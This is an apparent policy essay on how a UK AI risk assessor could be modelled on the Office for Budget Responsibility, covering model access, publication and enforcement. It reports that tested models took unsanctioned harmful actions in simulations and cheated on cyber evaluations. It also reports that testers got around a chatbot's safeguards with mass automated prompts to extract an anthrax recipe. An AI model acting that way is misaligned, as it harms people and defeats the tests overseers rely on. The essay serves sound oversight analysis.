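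Britain has said little about developers' refusals to give it access to models. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* recounts a 2024 Politico report that AISI had been unable to get some models for testing before release, despite the voluntary agreement at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee then asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to publish its reasons. In September 2026 British officials played down the reported White House request, and the government stressed in its statement how closely AISI worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and the Americans. Ministers also had diplomatic reasons for their reticence, so it can't all be blamed on fear of the companies. But the public still could not tell which models had not been tested in Britain.

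Joyce Hakmeh, a cyber policy specialist, told PoliticsHome that governments were "basically expecting the AI developer to police its own products". An outside tester who needs the developer's permission improves on that only for as long as the developer keeps granting access.

### Naming companies that refuse

Voluntary agreements can cover things that are hard to define in law, such as a version of the model without its safeguards, and the parties can change them quickly. They also suit a developer that wants to hear about its mistakes. But the developer can refuse access, its government can ask it to refuse, and the only penalty for refusing is embarrassment.

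Parliament could make refusing access more reliably embarrassing by requiring the assessor to publish a list of the models it had asked to test, with the date of each request, the date and kind of access it received, and any reason for refusal. The list would also record when access arrived too late to be useful. Companies could no longer count on officials to keep quiet, because officials would have to disclose every refusal rather than decide whether mentioning it was worth a quarrel.

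The list would work best on companies that advertise their concern for safety. It would have little effect on a company that could truthfully say the White House had told it to wait.

### A statutory demand

Parliament's committees are no longer willing to rely on companies' goodwill. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights pointed out in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that no regulator could test AI systems before release, and it called for a single AI regulator. Two months later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's protection, the second being a lack of statutory powers to access models.

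The business committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to provide evidence for their safety claims and give independent evaluators "meaningful access", according to a summary by SCL, a society for technology lawyers. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would lead to a new assessment. A new regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce the requirements, and AISI would supply technical evidence.

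This division would suit an assessor modelled on the OBR. It could demand access and report a refusal, and a regulator or a court would impose the penalty, so the testers would not also have to prosecute developers. But the bill needs to define "meaningful". Two days with the public version of a model might not be enough for a reliable result. The bill should cover the version the developer intends to release, a version without safeguards, the relevant logs and test results, enough time and computing power to run the tests properly, and an engineer to answer questions.

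A statutory demand could cover information as well as models, including models the developer uses only internally. It would be easiest to enforce against companies with staff and assets in Britain, such as Google DeepMind. The British office of an American developer might truthfully reply that its parent company controls the model. Parliament could authorise fines on the whole group and make it an offence to knowingly give false answers, but collecting a fine from a company with few British assets would be slow.

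The bill would also have to settle what happens when American authorities forbid disclosure. If it accepted a foreign order as an excuse, Washington could override the British duty whenever it liked. If it did not, Britain would be fining companies for obeying their own government, and I doubt that a minister would do that to a large American company in the middle of trade talks. It would be more realistic to excuse the company from the fine, publish that it had not given access, and let that affect whether it could sell the model in Britain.

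Compulsion might also reduce the amount and quality of the information companies share. Mulani and Whittlestone, who proposed only a voluntary scheme, warned of this and added that companies might avoid running evaluations that could reveal risks. A developer that never tests whether its model can help to build a weapon has no result to disclose. The bill could partly address this by requiring a minimum set of tests. Mulani and Whittlestone also suggested assurances about how the government would use the information, and perhaps some protection from liability. That protection should cover the disclosure but not the danger disclosed, or a company could report a fault and then not fix it.

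### A condition of sale

Parliament could instead require a developer to give the assessor access before selling a model in Britain. This would reach foreign companies without the need to collect fines from them, because a company that refused would lose its British customers. The assessor would only have to certify that it had received adequate access. A power to block sales based on test results would be a much larger step.

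The condition would put pressure on Britain as well as on the company. Hospitals, banks and software firms would go without a new model that their competitors abroad could use, and they would complain to ministers. A developer might also choose to release its model in Britain last. A threat to delay sales briefly is more credible than a threat to ban them permanently, so the bill should allow sales to begin as soon as the developer complies.

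This remedy would not have worked for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering the model to anyone outside the United States and Britain had no sale to prevent. The same is true of a model that a developer uses only in its own laboratory. A condition of sale would also do little about open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and British customers can download them without buying anything.

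All these models could still harm people in Britain, because an AI agent can attack a British computer even if no British customer uses it.

### An agreement with Washington

If the objection comes from the American government, Britain has to negotiate with it. An agreement could cover models, including those not on sale in Britain, and the results of American tests. The White House has signed its own deal for pre-deployment evaluations with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so it may soon hold results that AISI would like to see.

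A worldwide agreement such as Burnham's Manchester Compact looks difficult to reach. The business committee wants ministers to publish their aims for the G20, including cooperation on model access, within three months of its report. But Business Standard reports that Trump has called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme", and the Associated Press reports that he sees no need for international guardrails.

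A narrower agreement might suit him better. The reported request put American reviewers first but did not exclude Britain for good. Britain could accept that order if AISI were guaranteed each model within a fixed number of days after the American review began, and at least two or three weeks before release. Without such a deadline, the Americans could share a model the evening before its launch and still keep their promise. AISI would also have to convince them that it could keep the models secure.

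In return, British testers could share the work and the results with American agencies. AISI has a much larger budget than its American counterpart, and the Prime Minister's Office says Burnham is opening AISI's expertise to other countries. Either government could still refuse to renew the agreement or ignore it, and the other could not challenge this in court. Britain could respond by withholding its own test results, but both countries would then know less about the models.

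The two kinds of remedy work best together, because a statute would give a reluctant developer a reason to cooperate, and an agreement would make the US government less likely to stop a willing one from cooperating. Britain might still have no sale it could block and no promise it could invoke if a company kept a model like Mythos 5.1 in America with the US government's approval. In that case, the assessor's list should show the model as untested.

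## Publishing findings without interference or harm

After an assessor tests a model, someone has to decide what to publish about it and when. Parliament settled most of this for the OBR in a 2011 law. AISI has no such law, and it holds material that the OBR never handles, such as working methods for getting a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon.

### What the OBR has to publish

Section 8 of the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* requires the OBR, without exception, to publish every report it makes under its main duty, lay it before Parliament and send a copy to the Treasury.

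The OBR's duty to publish protects it more than a freedom to publish would. If its leaders could choose whether to publish a report, a minister could ask them to hold it back as a favour, and they would have to consider how a refusal might affect a working relationship they need. Under a duty to publish, they can reply that they are legally required to release it.

The Act requires the OBR to prepare its main reports, which makes the duty to publish reports harder to avoid. But the duty covers only reports, and much of what OBR staff tell the Treasury while preparing a forecast never appears in one.

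Under HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026), the OBR controls the content of its publications, so it may ask the Treasury for comments but does not have to. The chancellor chooses the date of each main forecast, and the Treasury Committee learns it at the same time as the OBR, or soon afterwards if Parliament is in recess. A missing forecast on Budget day would be obvious. The OBR chooses the dates of its other reports, but must announce them in advance and keep to a regular timetable.

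Ministers see much of the forecast before it is published. A chancellor cannot settle a Budget without knowing the forecast, so the Charter promises the government "full and timely access" to information and help from the OBR. The government judges how much access is reasonable and necessary, in consultation with the OBR. Ministers therefore learn of bad news while they can still object to how the OBR has expressed it.

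### A minister's comments on a draft

In late 2014, Treasury officials saw the OBR's December *Economic and fiscal outlook* before publication, under an arrangement called pre-release access. They asked for changes that went beyond correcting facts, and some of these requests came from the chief secretary to the Treasury, the chancellor's deputy. The Treasury Committee's *Reviewing the Office for Budget Responsibility report* (2016) concluded that the OBR had accepted some of the officials' suggestions, though without any material effect on its analysis, and that such suggestions appeared to be routine.

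The committee established this by having its staff read the emails, which the OBR was at first reluctant to provide. Andrew Tyrie, who chaired the committee, said the chief secretary's requests gave "the appearance of a Minister trying to lean on the OBR". He also called the OBR's reluctance a mistake. A forecaster might prefer to keep such an episode quiet because disclosing it would annoy the Treasury and might lead people to doubt a sound report.

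The committee could not see why ministers needed the draft, because they were unlikely to help check technical figures. It asked for a revised memorandum of understanding that would specify who could see drafts, for what purpose, and what changes they could suggest. Tyrie wanted any request that went beyond fact-checking and quality assurance to go straight to the OBR's leadership. The committee did not want to routinely publish all correspondence, in case officials and forecasters became less frank with each other, but it said it might inspect the emails again.

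In its June 2026 annual report, the Office for Budget Responsibility says that ministers, advisers and officials did not pressure it to change its analysis or conclusions. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is the OBR's own account. Parliament learned about the 2014 requests from the emails.

### Rumours before the Budget

People can also distort the public's view of a forecast before it is published, without changing its text. In autumn 2025 the press published unusually many stories about the OBR's unpublished figures. According to these stories, the OBR kept changing its mind, had improved its forecast at the last minute so that ministers could drop an income tax rise, and had chosen a convenient period for measuring interest rates. Richard Hughes, then the OBR's chair, later told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee that none of this was true. The OBR had made no changes after 31 October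 to its forecast of the public finances excluding new policies.

The OBR does not discuss its forecasts before publication, so it left the rumours uncorrected until after the Budget. Hughes then wrote to the Treasury Committee with the dates and figures, after the Treasury had agreed to the letter's publication. A Cabinet Office inquiry did not identify the source of one of the leaks, which appeared in a Financial Times article of 13 November, according to HM Treasury's *Budget Information Security Review* (2026).

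The OBR has since become less open about its timetable. It had begun to publish the stages of each forecast in advance to answer an accusation that it moved dates to suit the chancellor, but Hughes thought this had given journalists more to ask about. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) shows that the OBR did not publish the full timetable before the spring 2026 forecast. It also held back the autumn timetable for the foreword of the finished document.

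If the assessor stays silent while it writes its report, an AI company could tell journalists that its new model had passed the official tests. The bill should let the assessor correct a false account of its findings immediately, without asking the company or a minister for permission.

### The forecast at a guessable address

The OBR's worst publishing failure came from poor security. It ran its own website on WordPress, with an add-on called Download Monitor that can keep a file locked until a set time. At some point, someone switched on an option that let readers open documents in their browsers. The National Cyber Security Centre's technical investigation, *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026), explains that this option also exposed each file's real address, where the lock did not apply. The BBC (2025) pointed out that the addresses followed a pattern, so anyone who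 had seen the previous year's address could guess the next one.

Someone began trying the address of the November 2025 forecast at 3.22pm on the day before the Budget. The website received 534 requests for the file before it was on the site, and the NCSC thinks it highly likely that an automated program made 520 of them. At 11.30 the next morning, the OBR's web developer began to upload documents to what everyone involved believed was a private area. The first full download came at 11.35. Reuters published figures from the forecast at 11.41, after only 13 downloads. By 12.07, when the developer renamed the file, the total had passed 20,000. Rachel Reeves began her Budget speech at 12.34.

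Hughes apologised to MPs that day and asked the OBR's non-executives to investigate, with advice from Ciaran Martin. They reported on 1 December that they had found no evidence of a hostile attack or of deliberate release by staff, and concluded that the weakness had existed for some time. They called the incident "the worst failure in the 15-year history of the OBR" and placed ultimate responsibility on its leadership over the years, according to extracts that a minister read to MPs, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025).

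Hughes resigned the same day, which left the OBR without a chair for more than seven months. When the Conservatives asked whether anyone had pressed him to resign, the minister, James Murray, said the decision was a matter for Hughes (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

The non-executives' report counted 43 successful downloads, but the NCSC later counted at least 24,701. Most people had received copies from a separate company that stored the website's files to cope with heavy traffic, and the OBR had to obtain that company's records through its web host. The NCSC also found 16 successful requests for the March 2025 forecast before the end of that day's speech, while the first investigation had found one. Nobody can tell whether outsiders had seen earlier forecasts, because the logs went back only 12 months.

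The NCSC recommended that the OBR publish market-sensitive reports on GOV.UK, the government's website, which has secure tools for scheduling a release. The Treasury published the March 2026 forecast there on the OBR's behalf. By October, according to the OBR's *Announcements*, the OBR had its own GOV.UK page for the forecast and was still consulting on the future of its separate website.

When Parliament created the OBR, people thought a separate website was important to its independence. In March 2026, the Treasury controlled the release of a report that might have embarrassed the chancellor. The Treasury followed an agreed protocol, and there is no suggestion that it abused the arrangement, but a less scrupulous department could delay a report and blame a technical fault. An AI assessor could avoid this risk by publishing through its own account on the secure government platform, so that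 only its staff could schedule or stop a release.

The OBR's forecast had to stay secret only until 1.38pm, when Reeves finished speaking and the OBR published the whole document. A method for defeating a model's safeguards might remain dangerous for years, and no one could recall 20,000 copies of it. An AI assessor should therefore write its public report as a separate document and never upload the dangerous details to a public website, even in a locked area.

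### What AISI chooses to publish

AISI has published some findings quickly. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and AISI released its results six days later, according to a New York Times article that The Indian Express reprinted. These included the network-attack scores discussed earlier. No law required AISI to publish them, so its staff and the ministers who let them publish deserve credit for the speed.

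The same article reports that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain companies and government agencies. The article doesn't say whether a developer can correct a draft or ask for a finding to be left out. Readers therefore can't tell whether AISI left something out of a report to avoid helping attackers or because it had promised a company it would.

Developers publish some of AISI's findings. OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's document on its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. But a company could leave the most embarrassing result out of its document.

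Neither document lists any vulnerabilities found by AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy, reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had deleted, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. CAISI's staff continued to test models.

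The report that publication stopped comes from a single outlet, Transformer, which gives no reason for the stop. If the account is right, testers with good access and strong technical skills can keep working while the public hears nothing from them. British ministers could also stop AISI from publishing at any time.

### A publication clause for AI

An AI version of section 8 might read: "The assessor must publish a report on every assessment within 14 days of completing it. If the developer has not yet released the model, the assessor may wait for the release, but for no more than 60 days." AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after the announcement, which suggests that 14 days is achievable, although AISI may have done much of the work beforehand. The 60-day limit would stop a developer from keeping a finding secret indefinitely by only using the model internally.

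The OBR's regular timetable makes a missing forecast obvious, but outsiders wouldn't know when to expect an assessment of a new model. The assessor should give each assessment a number when testing begins and publish that number immediately, leaving out the model's name if the developer has not announced it. If the deadline then passed without a report or an official explanation, outsiders could see that a report was missing.

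The OBR gives Chancellors early access to its forecasts because they have to write a Budget around them. Ministers have no comparable need to see a draft report on an AI model, so the draft should go to the developer instead, whose engineers might notice that testers had used the wrong version or misread a result. The developer could have five working days to point out factual errors and identify trade secrets. Ministers could receive the final text a day before publication so that they were ready to answer questions. If testers found something urgent, they would warn the developer and the NCSC immediately.

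All comments on a draft should be in writing, and the assessor should publish a list of the changes it made in response. If anyone asks it to soften a conclusion, it should send the request to the parliamentary committee that oversees it. Tyrie's committee worried that publicity would make officials less frank. But these rules would cover only comments on a finished draft, so testers and engineers could still talk freely during the assessment.

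### Findings that would help an attacker

A New York Times reporter watched AISI's experts try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused at first, so they used a program to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The newspaper agreed not to name the system, for safety reasons. An official assessor would have to decide what to publish about a result like this.

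Full publication would include the prompts and any dangerous program or recipe the model produced. Other researchers could then repeat the test, which is the best protection against a mistaken or biased assessor, but terrorists could repeat it too. The assessor can safely publish most findings, such as a model's success rate on a simulated network or the fact that its safeguards held. The law should require the assessor to publish these in full. With reports numbered in sequence, a gap would reveal any that went unpublished.

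For the anthrax result, the assessor could publish a verdict and put the method in a confidential annex. The public report would name the model, state that its safeguards against biological weapons had failed, and give the time and effort needed to defeat them. The assessor would decide what went into the annex, and a committee of parliamentarians would read it and report whether the public verdict was a fair summary. The committee could then notice if the assessor had hidden a serious failure in the annex.

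The obvious candidate to review omissions is the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members already read secret material. However, the prime minister can have sensitive passages removed from its reports, and might use this power to hide a complaint about suppression. The bill should guarantee the committee the right to publish at least one sentence stating whether it is satisfied. Few politicians could tell whether an omitted prompt was dangerous or merely embarrassing to the developer, so the committee would also need technical advisers, though every extra reader would make a leak more likely.

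Delaying publication would give the developer time to repair the weakness. Even if the published verdict omitted the method, attackers would learn which model to try, and AISI's team needed only about six hours to break the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT. The assessor could delay publication by up to 30 days, after which the report would be published automatically unless the committee agreed to an extension. Anyone could then notice suppression by checking whether the report appeared on the promised date.

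Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they disclose it, but AI models change too quickly for that to be a sensible default. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 within five months of announcing Mythos Preview, so a 90-day delay would have covered more than half of that time. Readers might have learned about a weakness only when they were about to switch models. Delay also does less good for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. Waiting 30 days would not make a recipe for anthrax any safer to publish.

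The assessor could also publish a log of everything it withheld. Each entry would give the assessment number, the general type of information, the reason for withholding it, who requested this, who made the decision, and when the assessor would review it. Some entries would have to be vague, since even the phrase "a method for disabling hospital computers" might give an attacker an idea. The public would learn little about the risk from the log, but developers and ministers would find it much harder to have a finding removed secretly.

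A log based on poor records will be unreliable, as the OBR found when its first count of 43 downloads proved far too low. The non-executives should compare the assessor's log with its internal files every year, and the committee's staff should be able to inspect both without notice, much as the Treasury Committee's staff read the emails from 2014.

### Trade secrets and state secrets

Hughes told the Lords committee that the OBR's principle was to disclose any information it held that people wanted, unless there was a legal reason not to. He gave confidential taxpayer information and unfinished government policy as examples of exceptions. An AI assessor could start from the same presumption and add trade secrets to the exceptions.

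The bill would have to define a trade secret narrowly, because a developer could otherwise apply the term to almost anything it disliked. The developer should have to show that a competitor could use the information to build or improve a product. Details of how it trained a model might qualify, but a poor test result would not, even if competitors quoted it. The assessor would decide, and a developer that disagreed could ask a judge for a quick ruling on the disputed passage while the rest of the report came out on time.

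Ministers should be able to block publication of intelligence that the government has given the assessor, since the security agencies would otherwise stop sharing it. To do so, a minister would have to give a written direction, which would be copied to the committee and recorded in the log. Ministers should have no power over the assessor's own test results. If a test revealed a weakness in a water company's computers, the assessor itself could withhold details that would help an attacker.

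The assessor's leaders might still agree privately with a company to leave a finding out of the report, the annex and the log. The assessor's testers would be most likely to know, so the bill should let them take their evidence to the committee without risking their jobs or breaking the law on official secrets.

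## Connecting an assessment to a decision

An assessor with protected leaders, good access and the freedom to publish could still find that nobody acts on its reports. The OBR cannot order ministers to do anything, but chancellors usually respond to its main forecast because of the promises they have made and the investors who lend to the government. Few such pressures exist in AI, so a bill that copied only the OBR would probably create a much less influential body.

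### Why a chancellor acts on a forecast

While Rachel Reeves was preparing her Spring Statement in March 2025, the OBR's figures showed her missing her main fiscal rule by £4.1 billion. She made £14 billion of cuts, as City AM's *OBR chair* reported, and restored her headroom to £9.9 billion, the same as the previous October.

No law required her to do this. But the Treasury had adopted the OBR's forecast as its own, and she could not use a more optimistic one without explaining why. She had promised to meet the rule, and the forecast showed that she was about to break that promise. She was also due in Parliament on an announced date, and a chancellor cannot avoid Budgets for long because income tax lapses unless Parliament renews it every year. The government also borrows from investors almost every week, so any loss of confidence would soon have raised its borrowing costs.

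The OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability report* has much less of this support. The same office writes it under the same legal protection, and several witnesses praised it to the Treasury Committee. But its projections run 50 years ahead, where no fiscal rule applies and no chancellor has to present a Budget. In September 2026 the Treasury Committee had to ask the government to make time for MPs to debate the report. The committee also recommended a new ten-year forecast that would not affect the fiscal rules. That might improve discussion of long-term investment, but a chancellor who disliked the forecast could safely ignore it.

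Unless Parliament attaches a decision to them, an AI assessor's reports are likely to be treated like the 50-year projections.

### The Budget that had no forecast

On 23 September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, who had been chancellor for 17 days, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year, on top of large subsidies for energy bills. The OBR had sent him a draft forecast on his first day and offered to update it. He did not commission an update, so investors had no official estimate of what his plans would do to the national debt.

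The pound fell to a record low against the dollar on 26 September, and within a week the interest rate on 30-year government bonds had risen from below 4% to about 5%. Many pension funds had made investments that required them to find cash when bond prices fell. They sold bonds to raise it, which pushed prices down further, and on 28 September the Bank of England began buying bonds. Kwarteng lost his job on 14 October. His successor, Jeremy Hunt, cancelled most of the tax cuts three days later, and the prime minister, Liz Truss, announced her resignation on 20 October.

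The episode proves less about the OBR than its supporters sometimes claim, because investors had other reasons to sell. Ministers planned to fund the tax cuts by borrowing, Truss had dismissed the Treasury's most senior official two weeks earlier, and interest rates were rising around the world. An honest forecast might have alarmed investors more by showing how much debt the plans would add. It would probably have mattered most before the speech, when Kwarteng would have had to decide whether to announce the plans alongside it.

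The power of the lenders is less in doubt. A new chancellor cancelled most of the mini-budget within 24 days of its announcement, without an election or a court case.

The Labour government responded with the Budget Responsibility Act 2024, which added the rule on fiscally significant measures to the 2011 Act. The Treasury must request an OBR report before a minister announces such a measure to Parliament. The Charter sets the threshold at 1% of GDP in any year of the forecast, or a little over £30 billion today, and applies it to the combined total of measures announced together. Kwarteng's tax cuts would easily have exceeded it. The Act exempts temporary responses to an emergency, and the Charter treats a measure as temporary if ministers intend it to end within two years. Some of Kwarteng's energy subsidies might therefore have been exempt.

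The Act makes it much harder for a chancellor to avoid an assessment, but a chancellor who receives a terrible one can still go ahead. If the Treasury does not request an assessment, the OBR reports anyway, but the Act does not cancel or delay the measure. A giveaway of £25 billion falls below the threshold at which an assessment is required.

### Whose veto?

Some critics worry instead that the OBR already has too much influence. In November 2025 it lowered its assumption about annual productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points. That change alone took about £16 billion off expected revenue in 2029–30, more than Reeves's headroom that spring, although higher wages and prices more than made up for the loss. These critics argue that the OBR has a veto in practice, because a chancellor is legally free to choose any Budget but unelected economists decide which Budgets meet the rule on which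 she has staked her reputation.

The New Economics Foundation, a left-leaning think tank, puts much of the blame on the rules. Its paper *Calling Time* (2021) proposed replacing fixed numerical targets for debt and borrowing with "fiscal referees", a panel of experts who would judge whether the government's overall policy suited the economy. A fixed target can discourage useful investment, because the cost falls within the five-year forecast and much of the benefit comes after it. A panel could take the later benefit into account. But the referees would be unelected, like the OBR, and would have more discretion, because the OBR has to apply a target that ministers wrote.

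In 2026 the Treasury Committee replied that chancellors had brought the problem on themselves. Its chair, Dame Meg Hillier, said forecasts matter more when a government runs on "razor-thin margins". She called this "a feature of decision-making by Chancellors, not overreach by the OBR". Richard Hughes had made a similar point in 2025, saying that headroom of £9.9 billion left policy vulnerable to "very small changes" in the forecast. According to Care England's summary, Ben Zaranko told peers that governments run with minimal headroom and treat a favourable forecast change as "money to spend". The Lords Economic Affairs Committee found that a small buffer also leads to speculation about tax rises and a preoccupation with the headroom figure. Its chair, Lord Wood, called criticisms of the OBR "misguided", as City AM's *Labour peer tells Reeves not to use headroom as ‘piggy bank’* reported.

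This assigns responsibility correctly, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. The OBR's own probabilities imply that a chancellor would need about £50 billion of headroom for a 70% chance of meeting the main rule. Few chancellors will raise taxes by that much to make a forecaster's opinion matter less. As long as a government commits itself to a numerical target, whoever makes the estimates will have some power over the government.

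Republican political theory offers a better defence of that power. It holds that people are unfree when somebody has unchecked power over them, even if that person uses it kindly. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004) that politicians should hand some decisions, such as where to draw electoral boundaries, to arm's-length bodies because their own interests would distort the result. The same reasoning supports a fiscal council. A chancellor who controls both the Budget and the official account of its effects can mislead voters, and a council gives voters an independent account they can use to object.

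The defence fails if the council's own power goes unchecked. The OBR is reasonably well checked. It publishes its methods and errors, MPs question its leaders, and ministers can change the rules it applies. Elected politicians can also overrule the decisions that its forecasts prompt. Reeves's savings in March 2025 included cuts to disability and health benefits, and that July a revolt by Labour MPs forced ministers to abandon most of them. The OBR could only include the cost in its next forecast.

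The OBR cannot stop a Budget, but an AI assessor could end up with something closer to a veto if a law automatically banned any model that scored above a threshold. The testers' technical choices would then determine what companies could sell. The AI Security Institute has reported that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent may use in a test changes its measured capability. A tester who set that limit could therefore determine whether a model was banned, perhaps without meaning to. It would be safer for a score above the threshold to prompt a decision by somebody accountable instead of an automatic ban.

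### Looking for the lenders

AI has something like fiscal rules. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk and to follow a set process if a model exceeded them, as the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) recounts. OpenAI says in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model met the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, and that it strengthened its protections as a result. The rule therefore had an effect, but OpenAI wrote it, decided that Astra had met the threshold and chose the response, so it acted as both chancellor and forecaster.

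No department has to adopt AISI's findings as its own, and no event like Budget day forces anyone to respond to them. AI also has no equivalent of the government's lenders, although several groups could fill part of that role.

Investors in AI companies are the most obvious candidates, but their losses are limited. Suppose a developer worth £300 billion expects a new model to add £8 billion to its value, and the model has a 2% chance of causing £1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is £20 billion, so the country should expect to lose more from the release than the developer gains. Shareholders, however, cannot lose more than the company is worth. Even if courts made the company pay out everything it had, the shareholders' expected loss would be £6 billion, leaving them £2 billion ahead. A report that a model has dangerous abilities might also raise the share price, because the same abilities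 may attract customers.

Insurers would be more cautious, since they would pay for damage to other people. After a bad report, they could charge the developer a higher premium or refuse cover until it fixed the problem, which would be the closest equivalent to a rise in the government's borrowing costs. But they would only care about damage for which the developer was legally liable, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists inadequate liability among its ten gaps. Insurers also rely on most customers not claiming at once, and one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day, so they would probably cap or exclude the worst losses. Parliament could make cover compulsory, as it does for employers, and the state could guarantee the largest claims, as it does for terrorism, but building such a market would take years.

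Business customers could react faster. A bank that lets an AI agent work on its computers has a strong reason to care whether the agent does harmful things nobody asked for, and it may be able to switch suppliers within weeks. But customers act to protect themselves, and many of the people AI harms will not be customers. In November 2026 a cyberattack forced the government to take some of the Department for Work and Pensions' services offline. Burnham said that AI tools had enabled the attack, the Associated Press reported. The department could not have prevented it by choosing a different AI supplier.

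Public buyers have the same limitation, but ministers control them and could act without legislation. They could promise that no department would sign or renew a contract for a model while its developer had left a serious AISI finding unanswered for more than 30 days. AISI's findings would then have an official use and a deadline, and journalists could see when ministers broke their promise. The threat to a large developer would be modest, because the British public sector accounts for a small share of its sales. Departments that already relied on a model would also ask for exemptions, and ministers would be tempted to grant them.

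None of these groups could force a decision as quickly as the lenders did in 2022, so an AI risk assessor would have to rely more on the law to force decisions than the OBR does.

### One finding, four arrangements

On 28 September 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned harmful actions in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models. It did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI had begun releasing Astra on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*.

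OpenAI describes Astra as "significantly more robust" than its predecessor. Both accounts could be true, since AISI had removed safeguards that customers' versions have. But if a model often does harm without those safeguards, its safety depends heavily on them working. The sensible next step would be to repeat the test on the released version, with its safeguards on. The table shows who would have to organise this test, or take any other action, under each of four possible arrangements in Britain. The deadlines are illustrative.

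| Arrangement | Who must act | By when | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication alone | Nobody | No deadline | Astra stays on sale |
| Comply or explain | OpenAI repeats the test or publishes its reasons for refusing, and a minister then says whether the government accepts them | OpenAI by 12 October, the minister by 26 October | AISI reports the silence to a parliamentary committee, and Astra stays on sale |
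| Finding that binds a separate regulator | The regulator orders a new test, restricts Astra or publishes its reasons for doing neither | 12 October | OpenAI cannot take on new British customers for Astra until the regulator decides |
| One body that assesses and regulates | The body decides whether to license Astra | Before the release | OpenAI cannot release Astra in Britain |

Britain relies on publication alone to connect an assessment to a decision. Publication is cheap, and AISI can report an awkward result without having to defend it in court. Customers and journalists can put pressure on the developer, which may want to fix the problem anyway. But the public learned of this result 25 days after the release began, and nobody then had to act on it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action "when public and company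 safety assessments differ", and Astra is close to being such a case.

A comply-or-explain rule would at least require the government to answer an assessment. Britain has tried this in climate policy. The Climate Change Act 2008 created the independent Climate Change Committee, which recommends legal limits on the country's emissions over five-year periods. Ministers who set a different limit must explain why. The committee also reports on progress every summer, and the government must reply by 15 October.

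Ministers set each of the first six limits at the level the committee recommended, but they have been much slower to adopt policies that would meet those limits. In its 2024 progress report, the committee found credible plans for only about a third of the emissions cuts needed to reach the 2030 target. A distant limit mostly binds a minister's successors, while a policy on boilers or flights annoys voters now, so ministers tend to accept the committee's advice on targets and explain why they haven't followed its advice on policies. Campaigners persuaded the High Court in 2022 and 2024 that the government's climate plans were unlawful, but those cases relied on duties that the Act places directly on ministers, since failing to follow the committee's advice was not enough to make the plans unlawful.

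The government's cap on welfare spending worked in a similar way, requiring ministers who breached it to justify themselves to the House of Commons. A government with a majority can usually get its explanation accepted. When the OBR first found a breach, in 2015, ministers proposed a motion calling it justified, and MPs passed it.

An AI company would find explaining easier still. OpenAI could truthfully say that AISI had tested an early version without safeguards, and it would have met its duty without running another test. The bill should therefore require the developer to answer the specific evidence, and let the assessor publish a reply. It would also need short deadlines. Recipients of safety recommendations from Britain's air accident investigators have 90 days to say what they will do or why they will do nothing. That would be too long for a model already on sale.

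The law could go further by requiring a separate regulator to make a decision in response to a finding, while leaving it free to choose which one. That freedom matters because AI tests are easy to dispute. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations, and OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably ask whether a particular score measured what the testers thought it did. If a score automatically took Astra off the market, that dispute would become a court case about the company's sales. A regulator could hear OpenAI's side and order a better test before deciding.

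The temporary limit on new customers would stop the regulator from avoiding a difficult decision by doing nothing. It could also punish OpenAI for an official's slowness, so the company should be able to ask a judge to lift the limit within days. Existing customers could keep using the model, because switching it off without warning might disrupt a hospital or a bank.

A single body that both assesses and regulates doesn't have to pass its findings to anyone else. AISI tested Astra before its release, and with the power to license models, it could have required a second test before OpenAI sold anything in Britain. Britain's medicines regulator works roughly this way. Its delays protect patients from harmful drugs but also keep useful ones from them. A slow AI licensing body could similarly keep useful models from British hospitals and companies, including models that help defend against cyberattacks.

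### Should AISI become the regulator?

In a 2024 joint paper, the Tony Blair Institute and groups it convened from industry, academia and civil society recommended making AISI an independent statutory body that would develop tests, promote international standards and support outside assessments. It would advise existing regulators but have no powers of its own. They compared this with the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's centre for measurement science, and with the National Data Guardian, who issues guidance on health data while a separate commissioner enforces the law. They also warned that ministers had promised independence to another advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and never delivered it.

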